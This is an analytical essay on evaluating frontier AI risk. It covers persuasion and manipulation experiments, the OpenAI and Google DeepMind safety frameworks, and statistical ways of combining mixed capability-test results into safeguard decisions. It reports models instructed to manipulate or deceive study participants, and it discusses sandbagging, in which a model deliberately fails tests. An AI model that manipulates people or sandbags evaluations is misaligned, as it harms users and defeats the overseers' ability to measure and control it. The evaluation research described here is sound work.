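The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health. In health, when the model was given a goal but was not told to manipulate, participants were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who had read the cards. That may be due to the cards as much as the model, because Akbulut and colleagues presented them as focus group reviews and they were unusually persuasive. Results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. One experiment in one country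 is therefore weak evidence about a model that people use in many countries and for many purposes.

People's behaviour did not always change with their opinions. On public policy, people who talked to Gemini were more likely than those who read cards to change their views and to sign a petition, but Akbulut and colleagues report no significant difference in donations. This seems to contradict the Save the Children result, but the tasks were different. Claude argued for donating to a famous charity, whereas Gemini argued about a policy, and only afterwards could participants give to an unfamiliar campaign group. A test of opinion change is a limited measure of whether a model can get people to act.

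### Does a model that manipulates more succeed more?

If manipulative language predicted success, developers could search transcripts for it and run far fewer experiments on people. To test this, Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini in one condition to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

On public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed opinions or behaviour. In finance and health, however, the version told to manipulate did better on at least one measure of opinion.

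Results also differed by technique. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it had disparaged other people or encouraged distrust of the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt because participants were already resisting.

In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues got a similar result for lying. When they told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. However, telling GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, generally the most persuasive strategy, reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. A developer who tested only for deliberate deception could miss this drop in accuracy, because nobody had told the model to deceive.

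The number of manipulative techniques a model uses is therefore not good evidence that it can or can't change minds. The count is still useful to anyone who thinks attempted manipulation is wrong in itself, and Google DeepMind (2026) argues that measuring both attempts and success will help it design better safeguards.

### From one conversation to harm at scale

All these experiments estimate an average effect on people who had agreed to take part. The effect on a population also depends on how many people the model reaches, how many stay in the conversation and how long the change lasts:

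lasting changes of mind = people reached × share who stay × share who change their minds × share of changes that last

The numbers in this example are invented. One campaign sends a chatbot's messages to a million strangers, another runs an advert, and a third builds the same chatbot into an app that people already use to talk about politics.

| | Chatbot messaging strangers | Advert | Same chatbot in a popular app |
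|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who stay to the end | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| Share of those who change their minds | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of changes that last | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Lasting changes of mind | 150 | 750 | 30,000 |

The advert is one hundredth as persuasive as either chatbot, but it changes five times as many minds as the chatbot that messages strangers. The two chatbots would score the same in a laboratory, yet one has 200 times the effect of the other.

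There is little evidence about the real values. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting, though they had signed up for a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both of their studies that people may not sit through long, fact-filled political discussions elsewhere. According to the 2026 paper, exposure also tends to vary far more than persuasiveness, so reach may matter more than skill. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Rival campaigns might also cancel out each other's effects.

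The experiments support the claim that models are better than human experts at changing opinions in a text conversation. They don't establish that a model could swing an election, but a small average effect doesn't rule that out, because very few votes can decide a close election.

### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose differently

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, each graded from low to critical. Version 2 removed it and did not include it among the "research categories" that the company studies but does not yet track. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

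Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi could find no technical reason for leaving persuasion out except the last criterion. He accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with after they start, but objects that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo by then. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also singled out the removal of persuasion.

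The measurability criterion seems to me at least as good a reason. It calls for tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and testing the effect of one conversation doesn't do that. But OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category for that reason, since it created those categories partly for risks it can't yet measure rigorously.

Google DeepMind (2025) added its harmful-manipulation level on 22 September. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The definition gives no number for "substantially". A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

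The two companies may disagree less about the risk than their policies suggest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) advises against very costly security for models at this level because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is similar to OpenAI's criterion about immediate or irreversible harm, but Google DeepMind uses it to limit precautions rather than to exclude the risk from its framework.

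Another argument against both policies is that persuasion may not be mainly a frontier risk. In the 2025 study, extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the most advanced models would not stop someone from training a small one to persuade.

Google DeepMind kept its manipulation level in version 3.1 of its framework, in April 2026, and raised the recommended security to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It calls the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), an entry in a third-party tracker, still listed the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in July. OpenAI's rewrite is apparently not out yet, so persuasion seems to remain outside the framework.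 Google would have to make a documented safety case before widely releasing a model that reached its manipulation level, while an OpenAI model with the same persuasive ability would not trigger any requirement under the Preparedness Framework.

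## How can conflicting results be combined into one judgement?

OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind-6 at High after the model exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four biology tests. OpenAI would have reached the same classification by requiring only one positive result, but not by requiring all four. Its framework contains neither rule, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to integrate capability assessments into broader risk models as an open question. But combining several results into one classification always involves weighting them somehow, so it helps to know how simple rules behave.

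### Counting positives

Suppose a developer gives every model four tests. Each test is positive for 80% of models that have the dangerous capability and negative for 90% of models that don't. Suppose also that the tests are independent within each group, so the result of one test doesn't change the chance of a positive result on another.

| Positives needed | Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared |
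|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% | 0.9⁴ = 66% |
| At least two | 1 − 0.2⁴ − 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ = 97% | 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 95% |
| At least three | 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 82% | 1 − 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 99.6% |
| All four | 0.8⁴ = 41% | 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99% |

Under the one-positive rule, the developer misses a dangerous model only if all four tests miss it, which happens about once in 600 times. But a single false positive is enough to cause a false alarm, and this happens with a third of safe models. Requiring four positives almost eliminates false alarms but misses most of the dangerous models. (The middle rows include a multiplier of 4 because any of the four tests could be the one that disagrees with the rest.) Requiring two positives produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than any single test, though the best choice depends on how serious each kind of error is.

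The two extreme rules get worse as developers add tests. With ten tests of the same quality, a one-positive rule would clear only 35% of safe models, and an all-positive rule would catch only 11% of dangerous ones. A developer who promised to act only if every test was positive could therefore make a finding of danger less likely by adding another test.

Toxicologists have long experience with the one-positive rule. They use a battery of tests to find out whether a chemical might cause cancer by damaging DNA, because no single test detects every such chemical (*Correlation between the results of in vitro and in vivo chromosomal damage*). *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* describes how Kirkland and colleagues checked a battery of three cell tests against a database of over 700 chemicals. The battery detected 93% of the chemicals that cause cancer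 in rodents, but about 80% of the 177 that do not were also positive on at least one test. If the three tests were independent and equally good at clearing those 177 chemicals, each must have cleared only about 58% of them.

Regulators have responded partly by dropping tests. According to *Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites*, drug and cosmetics regulators accept that three cell tests are unnecessary, because combining more tests caught more carcinogens but tended to clear fewer harmless chemicals.

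Toxicologists also treat a positive as a reason to test further. *Multiple-endpoint in vitro carcinogenicity test in human cell line TK6* describes a tiered system in which the results on cells determine whether researchers test the chemical on animals. If a chemical is positive in cells but negative in animals, toxicologists call the cell result a "misleading" positive. This fits a broader approach called weight of evidence, in which assessors consider how relevant and reliable each result is instead of counting results.

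OpenAI's "deep dive" is similar, but a tiered system needs a good second test. If the developer in the example followed up every positive with a study that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones, the whole procedure would catch 90% and clear 98%, again assuming independence. But the laboratory trial with 153 novices had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A follow-up study that weak would let through nearly two thirds of the dangerous models that the first tests had caught. Toxicologists can call a cell result misleading because they trust the animal result more, but AI developers don't yet have good grounds to trust a negative trial in the same way.

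### When every step is necessary

Averaging is another common way to combine scores, but it can be badly wrong when a harm requires several steps to all succeed. Suppose there are five steps, and a model's chances of completing each one, once it has completed the earlier ones, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.72, which sounds alarming, but the chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.06.

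The average is also a poor guide to which improvements matter. If a new model did the first four steps perfectly but was no better at the last, the average would rise to 0.82, but the chance of completing the chain would rise only to 0.10. If the new model improved only at the last step, from 0.1 to 0.5, the average would rise to 0.80, slightly less than in the first case, but the chance of completing the chain would rise to 0.29.

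Multiplying the model's own success rates is right only if the model has to do every step itself, by one route and in one attempt. If a person can do the last step with a 0.9 chance of success, the chance for the whole chain rises from 0.06 to 0.52. If the model instead makes ten independent attempts at the last step, its chance of success at that step rises from 0.1 to 0.65, and the chance for the whole chain rises to 0.38, as long as the attacker can recognise failures and loses little from each one.

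CSIS describes a harmless case in which researchers succeeded by making many attempts. In August 2026 the researchers reported using AI models to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% was enough because the laboratory could test hundreds of designs, but it would be little use to someone who could test only one.

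CSIS uses an analogy of ladders and gates to explain why the actor matters so much. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach it, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Few actors start at the bottom, a state least of all, and AI can supply some of the missing rungs. The risk depends on the rungs that are still missing after that. (A higher gate is harder to reach, but the harm beyond it is not necessarily worse.)

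In the five-step example, 0.06 is a reasonable estimate for someone who has only the model, but far too low for someone who also employs an expert in the fifth step. The model doesn't always add most to the risk from experts, since a team that could already do all five steps may only work somewhat faster with it. Evaluators therefore have to do this calculation separately for each type of actor, with and without the model. CSIS recommends this comparison for novices, experts, organisations and states.

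### Keeping the scores apart

Evaluators can also report the scores separately instead of combining them. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and reported a profile with three entries. The first is hazardous knowledge, measured with 3,773 multiple-choice questions, though most of these cover general science that a misuser would need first. The second is defence, or how well a model resists an automated attacker that presses it for dangerous help over five rounds. The third covers both how often a model fails to comply with a harmful request and how usable its answers are when it does.

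Jin and colleagues argue that adding these entries would be meaningless because they have different units. Relying on any one entry would also be misleading, because one model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, while another may refuse nearly all requests but give very usable answers to the few it accepts.

The results support keeping the entries separate. Correlations between knowledge, defence and the usability of answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so no entry could replace another. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family and the usability of compliant answers did not fall, but defence followed no common trend. Defence scores ranged from 60.2 out of 100 for DeepSeek-V3 to 99.6 for two Claude models.

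However, FUSE's profile covers more than what a safety framework means by a capability, because it includes defence, which is a safeguard. A developer deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold would look mainly at its knowledge and the quality of its compliant answers. The scores for answer quality are unreliable as absolute measures because the AI judge scored answers 18.4 points higher out of 100 than three human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use them only to rank models.

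Multiplying the share of requests a model complies with by the average severity of its answers gives the expected harm per request. For example, a hypothetical model that complies with 5% of requests at an average severity of 60 scores 3, while one that complies with 80% at an average severity of 50 scores 40. Multiplying these numbers makes sense because an answer can do harm only if the model gives it. There is no similar reason to add a knowledge score to a refusal rate.

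If one model's profile is worse on every entry, the comparison is easy. Otherwise somebody has to decide which entries matter more, and that choice can change the result a lot. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lets users make such choices themselves. Its index gives 18 models safety scores based on 19 public benchmarks, mostly of harmful behaviour rather than capability. Each question comes in five altered versions, and users can choose between a model's average score over the versions and its worst. Switching from average to worst lowers the scores by 14 to 37 points. Users can also change how much a model's general capability counts against it, which can reorder the ranking.

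Some of the drop from average to worst could be chance. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each version safely would average 90%, but it would answer all five versions safely only 59% of the time. Like pass@10, the worst score is still the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can reword a request and try again.

### Easy tests and hard tests

When a model passes an easy test and fails a hard one, the two results are consistent. They place the model's ability somewhere between the two levels of difficulty, just as a high jumper who clears 1.2 metres and fails at 1.8 has a limit somewhere between those heights. Treating the results as votes, one positive and one negative, would lose this information.

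FUSE's knowledge score uses a formula that makes the point precisely. It comes from item response theory, which places questions and test-takers on a single scale. For a question with four options, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. A model with an ability of 0 has a 96% chance of answering a question of difficulty −3, and a 29% chance at difficulty +3, hardly better than guessing. So a pass on the easy questions and a failure on the hard ones is what the formula predicts.

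Early cyber tests showed this pattern. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in an evaluation of five models from 2024, every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles rated at up to 32 minutes but very few of the longer ones. A developer could infer that the models' limit was around the puzzles that take a top team half an hour.

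When a model passes an easy test but fails a hard one, the decision depends on where the capability threshold lies. If the threshold is below the level of the easy test, the model has reached it, and if it is above the level of the hard test, the model has not. If the threshold falls between them, the developer needs a test of intermediate difficulty, and more tests at the easy or hard level will not help.

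This reasoning works only if both tests measure the same ability. A virology exam and a laboratory trial measure different abilities, so passing the exam and failing the trial does not place a model between the two on a single scale of difficulty. The difficulty ratings also have to suit models, and Irregular's did not fully suit GPT-6 Astra.

### Updating on each result

Voting gives every test the same weight, whereas Bayesian updating weights each result by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. The evaluator starts with a prior, the probability before any testing that the model has the capability, and converts it into odds by dividing it by the probability that the model lacks the capability. The evaluator then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of each result to get the new odds.

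In the four-test example, a positive has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a negative has one of 0.2/0.9 = 2/9. Suppose the prior is 0.30 and the model gets two positives and two negatives. The new odds are

(0.3/0.7) × 8 × 8 × 2/9 × 2/9 = 1.35

which is a probability of 1.35/2.35, or 0.58. The results are evenly split, but the probability has nearly doubled because a positive on these tests is stronger evidence than a negative. With one positive and three negatives, the probability would be about 0.04, yet the one-positive rule would treat the model as dangerous.

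The answer depends on the prior, so two people can agree about every test and still disagree about the model. If the prior is 0.10, the same four results raise it to 0.26, and if it is 0.60, they raise it to 0.83.

The result depends even more on whether the tests are independent. Suppose the two positive tests are virology exams so similar that any model passing one will pass the other. The second pass adds no information, so the evaluator should count the factor of 8 only once. The probability then falls to 0.14, below its starting value.

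| Which results are duplicates | Calculation of the odds | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.3/0.7) × 8² × (2/9)² | 0.58 |
| The two positives | (0.3/0.7) × 8 × (2/9)² | 0.14 |
| The two negatives | (0.3/0.7) × 8² × (2/9) | 0.86 |
| Both pairs | (0.3/0.7) × 8 × (2/9) | 0.43 |

The same four scores can thus support a probability of 0.14 or 0.86, depending on how much the tests duplicate one another, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Voting has the same problem. If all four tests were duplicates, every row of the earlier table would show 80% and 90%, and the developer would have gained nothing by running more than one.

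Real tests are rarely duplicates, but they often share weaknesses. Several exams may draw on the same textbook knowledge, and one team may run them all with the same prompts and automated grader. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails tests, would be an especially damaging shared weakness. If one dangerous model in ten recognised and sandbagged every test, no rule based on counting positive results could catch more than 90% of dangerous models, however many tests the developer added.

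In biology, positive results are the most likely to overlap, because most of them come from written tests. If a model outscores experts on five exams, that is much weaker evidence that it would help a novice than five independent results would be.

Negative results can also be weak evidence. If a model counts as dangerous when it doubles a novice's odds of completing the work, the laboratory trial would have missed that effect 64% of the time. If models had no effect, the trial would have found nothing 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The likelihood ratio of its negative result is therefore 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, which lowers a prior of 0.30 only to 0.22. If "dangerous" instead means tripling the odds, the same result lowers the prior to 0.11.

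*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, so the 80% catch rate in the example looks optimistic. If the two tests with negative results caught only half of dangerous models, the probability that the model is dangerous after the two-two split would be 0.89 instead of 0.58.

The best remedy for overlap is to choose tests that fail for different reasons. Murray and colleagues recommend developing complementary methods with independent weaknesses, so that agreement between them is stronger evidence. By that standard, a developer that has already given its model three virology exams would learn more from a small uplift trial run by someone else than from a fourth exam.

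Evaluators can also account for the overlap in the calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which quantities depend on which. For example, two exams could both depend on a node for "knows virology". If the first exam largely settles whether the model knows virology, the second adds little. However, the evaluator needs a probability for every link, and there are no data for most of them.

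### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Measuring how often a test detects dangerous models would require a large collection of models known to be dangerous, and nobody has one. SaferAI's researchers have instead tried asking experts to estimate how test scores relate to real attacks.

In their pilot study, Murray and colleagues considered a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. Cybersecurity experts looked at five Cybench puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it with others and revised it, and the researchers averaged the revised estimates. The experts thought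 that the models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

These numbers come from only five experts. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding what was asked. The experts worked in two groups, which came to different views. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55–60%, while both remaining members of the other gave 33%. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that has it. The group with the lower estimates thought that success on isolated puzzles was a poor guide to the messier work of making malware.

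Experts' estimates can duplicate each other, just as test results can. One member of the higher group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion, so the five estimates were probably closer to two independent opinions than to five. Their average is 48%, which none of the five experts gave.

A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated

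expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if each step in a chain succeeds, and the probability of each step depends on the step before. When an attacker has several methods for one step, the risk model must include a rule for combining their success rates. Suppose two independent methods have success rates of 40% and 50%. If the attacker needs both, the chance of completing the step is 20%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 70%. If the attacker can try only one, it is at best 50%. A developer with two test scores for the same step needs to know which of these cases applies before combining them.

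Nine human experts assessed one of the nine attacks, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts. On the attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Such gaps are likely when estimates are multiplied together, since three quantities that are each a little over twice as high give a product ten times as high.

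The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk from seven of the nine attacks. It seemed to reduce the risk from the other two, which the researchers attributed partly to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The study is also limited because each factor depends on a single benchmark, no benchmark tests social engineering, every step either succeeds or fails completely, and defenders do not react. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the comparisons between risks may be useful.

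### Judgement or formula?

One argument for leaving the final step to expert judgement is that catch rates and overlaps have to be guessed. A formula can turn those guesses into a probability with two decimal places, and readers may forget how uncertain the inputs were. The Frontier Model Forum reports no consensus on how to estimate real-world risk from even the most realistic simulations, and says that any approach involves significant judgement.

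A panel of experts can also use information that a formula leaves out. Its members can discount a failure if the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, or a success if the evaluator had misconfigured a router. They can consider evidence that nobody planned to collect, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer that knows a formula counts every test equally can also choose tests that will give the result it wants.

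Experts who combine results by judgement make the same guesses that a formal calculation requires, but don't write them down. A panel that decides a negative trial outweighs three positive exams has assumed something about how often a dangerous model would fail that trial, and outsiders can't check the assumption if the panel never states it. Experts may also count overlapping tests as separate evidence without noticing. If the panel works for the developer, it has a commercial reason to discount inconvenient results.

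Murray and colleagues add that giving numbers helps experts find exactly where they disagree. The pilot study supports this. Both groups had the same information about what the model could do, but their estimates differed because they disagreed about whether solving hacking puzzles predicts success with real malware. Researchers could investigate that question, for instance with an uplift trial. A panel that had only called the risk "moderate" might never have discovered the disagreement.

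The reply seems right about writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't justify letting the formula decide. The calculation would be more useful as a check on the panel. Before testing, the panel would record its prior, how often it expects dangerous and safe models to pass each test, and which tests share weaknesses. Afterwards, it would compare its own conclusion with the calculated one and explain any difference.

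Rough numbers are good enough for this if the panel also tries other plausible values. If the probability stays above 0.8 under all of them, it doesn't matter much that the inputs were guesses. If it moves between 0.14 and 0.58 depending on whether two exams are duplicates, the panel should compare many models' results on both exams to find out how much the exams overlap before it classifies the model.

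## How does the decision threshold change what a mixed result means?

In the four-test example, the probability that the model was dangerous was 0.58 if the two virology exams were independent and 0.14 if they duplicated each other. Finding out which is right would take results from many models. The developer can skip that work if it would make the same decision at either probability. Whether the decision would change depends on how bad the developer thinks each kind of mistake is.

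### The probability at which safeguards are worth applying

A developer raises a false alarm if it applies stronger safeguards to a model that lacks the dangerous capability. Call the cost of that F. A miss is the opposite mistake, leaving the safeguards off a model that has the capability, and its cost is M. If the model has the capability with probability p, applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because they are a mistake only if the model lacks the capability. Leaving them off has an expected cost of p × M. Applying them is the better choice when

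p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either mistake.

| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Apply safeguards above | Decision at 0.58 | Decision at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
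| Half as bad | 0.67 | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| Twice as bad | 0.33 | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 20 times as bad | 0.05 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The dispute about the exams changes the decision only if a miss is between about 0.7 and 6 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad should apply the safeguards now, without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

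A low threshold also makes a model hard to clear. The prior in the example was 0.30, so at a threshold of 0.05 the developer should apply safeguards before any testing, and test results can only justify removing them. One positive and three negative results would be enough, since they lower the probability to 0.04. The laboratory trial with 153 novices would not be enough, because its negative result was so weak that the developer would need six independent trials like it to get from 0.30 to below 0.05.

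How bad a miss is relative to a false alarm also determines which counting rule to use. With that prior and four independent tests, requiring two positives minimizes expected harm when a miss is between about 0.7 and 27 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is worse than that, a single positive should be enough to trigger safeguards.

So far the example assumes that safeguards work perfectly. Suppose applying them always has a downside equal to 1 unit of harm, and a dangerous model without them would do 21 units of harm. Perfect safeguards then save 20 units on balance, which gives the threshold of 1/21. Safeguards that stop only half the harm prevent 10.5 units with the same downside, so the threshold rises to 1/10.5, or about 0.10. Real safeguards are imperfect. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned it is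 "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks.

Each level of safeguard also has its own threshold. In another invented case, a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Monitoring its users has a downside of 1 unit and prevents 50 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/50, or 0.02. Restricting access as well adds a downside of 9 units and prevents another 40 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only above 9/40, or about 0.23. At 0.14 the developer should monitor, and at 0.58 it should do both. The disagreement about the exams therefore affects only whether to restrict access, and monitoring can start before it is resolved.

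### Why people disagree about the costs

Nobody has measured M for a catastrophic misuse. A dangerous model causes harm only if someone tries to use it, gets past the other obstacles and would have failed without it. Suppose a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If releasing the model without safeguards adds a one in ten chance of such an attack, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and if it adds a one in a thousand chance, the expected loss is 10. Suppose also that a false alarm would slow medical research enough that 50 more people die. The threshold is then about 0.05 on the first estimate and 0.83 on the second. No such attack has happened so far, which is consistent with both estimates, so we can't yet tell from experience which is closer.

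F is easier to observe, at least in part. OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6, its biology model, only to organisations it approves. Infobae reports that applicants must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who has access, and that qualified people must review the model's output before it informs an experiment or a publication. The model scored 49.6% on OpenAI's own test of medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous version. A chemist whose employer does not qualify loses some of that help, whether or not the model could help a novice make a weapon.

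In cyber, precaution can weaken defence. After a US export-control order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. The government lifted the curbs only around the start of July, once Anthropic had added safeguards. Even then, Mythos, which is meant for cybersecurity professionals, remained available only to some "trusted" US organisations, according to Cyprus Mail. Losing the two models for three weeks hurt people who were using them to fix flaws. That doesn't make the order a false alarm, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the models in that time.

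A false alarm loses the developer revenue, while the public bears most of the damage from a miss. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set a higher threshold than the public would choose, even if everyone is honest about the evidence. This is one reason to have someone outside the product team check the decision. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and gave seven of them zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

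Competition can raise the threshold further. If a rival already sells an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so a miss by the second company adds less harm. If M falls from 20 times F to twice F, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.33. The dispute between 0.58 and 0.14 then matters again, because the threshold lies between them. Each company's reasoning may be sound on its own, but if they all reason this way, every threshold rises and nobody applies the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

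### "Shown to have" and "cannot rule out"

Companies usually express their choice of threshold as a burden of proof, and rarely state a cost ratio or a probability. One standard has the developer apply safeguards once tests have shown that the model has the capability, while the other has the developer apply them unless tests have ruled it out.

The formula shows how far apart these two standards are. If "shown" means a probability of at least 0.95, a developer who waits for that is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. If "ruled out" means a probability below 0.05, a developer using the other standard is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Most mixed results give a probability somewhere in between, as 0.58 and 0.14 both do, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof rather than the tests. "Cannot rule out" also needs a numerical threshold, because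 no finite set of tests brings the probability to zero.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was still using something close to the first standard. It said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would qualify them as High. But it did not classify o3, then its leading reasoning model, as High.

Anthropic applied the second standard to Claude Opus 4. When it released the model in May 2025, it used ASL-3, the stronger tier of safeguards in its policy at the time, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It did not claim to have shown that the model had crossed the threshold. The written tests gave reason for concern. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* notes that in April researchers had found that models such as GPT-4o outperformed most human virologists on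 the Virology Capabilities Test. But no large trial had yet tested whether such knowledge helps a novice in the laboratory, though Anthropic had its own uplift experiment. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, was still below its thresholds of concern. It therefore treated two related models differently based on their results on the same set of tests.

ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user, was the first model OpenAI classified as High in biology. In June, OpenAI had said it expected some successors of o3 to reach that level (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*). When the agent came out in July, Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could guide a novice to severe biological harm but had activated the safeguards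 anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that these included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. The magazine also quoted a post on X by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, called the classification a significant step.

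The evidence had not obviously changed as much as the classification. OpenAI lacked definitive proof for o3 in April and for the agent in July. The agent was more capable, and its ability to use tools may have justified a higher probability, but OpenAI also seems to have moved the burden of proof. It used the same reasoning the next month for the strongest version of GPT-5, saying in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it lacked definitive evidence and had chosen "a precautionary approach". The first large laboratory trial was under way that summer, but its result would have been too uncertain to show whether the agent belonged at High.

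OpenAI applied the same standard to cybersecurity with **GPT-5.3-Codex**, a coding model it released in February 2026. By December 2025 it was already assuming that new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg Government brief. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI again said that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. This probably happens to any model that does well on tests designed only to rule out a capability. Success on practice targets shows only part of what High in cybersecurity requires.

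A precautionary judgment can give way to a firmer conclusion. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, then gathered more evidence and concluded on 1 September that the model met the threshold. This took less than a month because OpenAI could safely let Astra attack real software. In biology, conclusive evidence takes much longer to collect, and some of it would be too dangerous to collect at all, so "cannot rule out" may remain the basis for a High classification for years.

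### Safety buffers

Developers can also build caution into a test before they see any results, by deciding to act at a lower score than the one at which the danger is thought to begin. The gap between the two scores is called a safety buffer. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include such buffers because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

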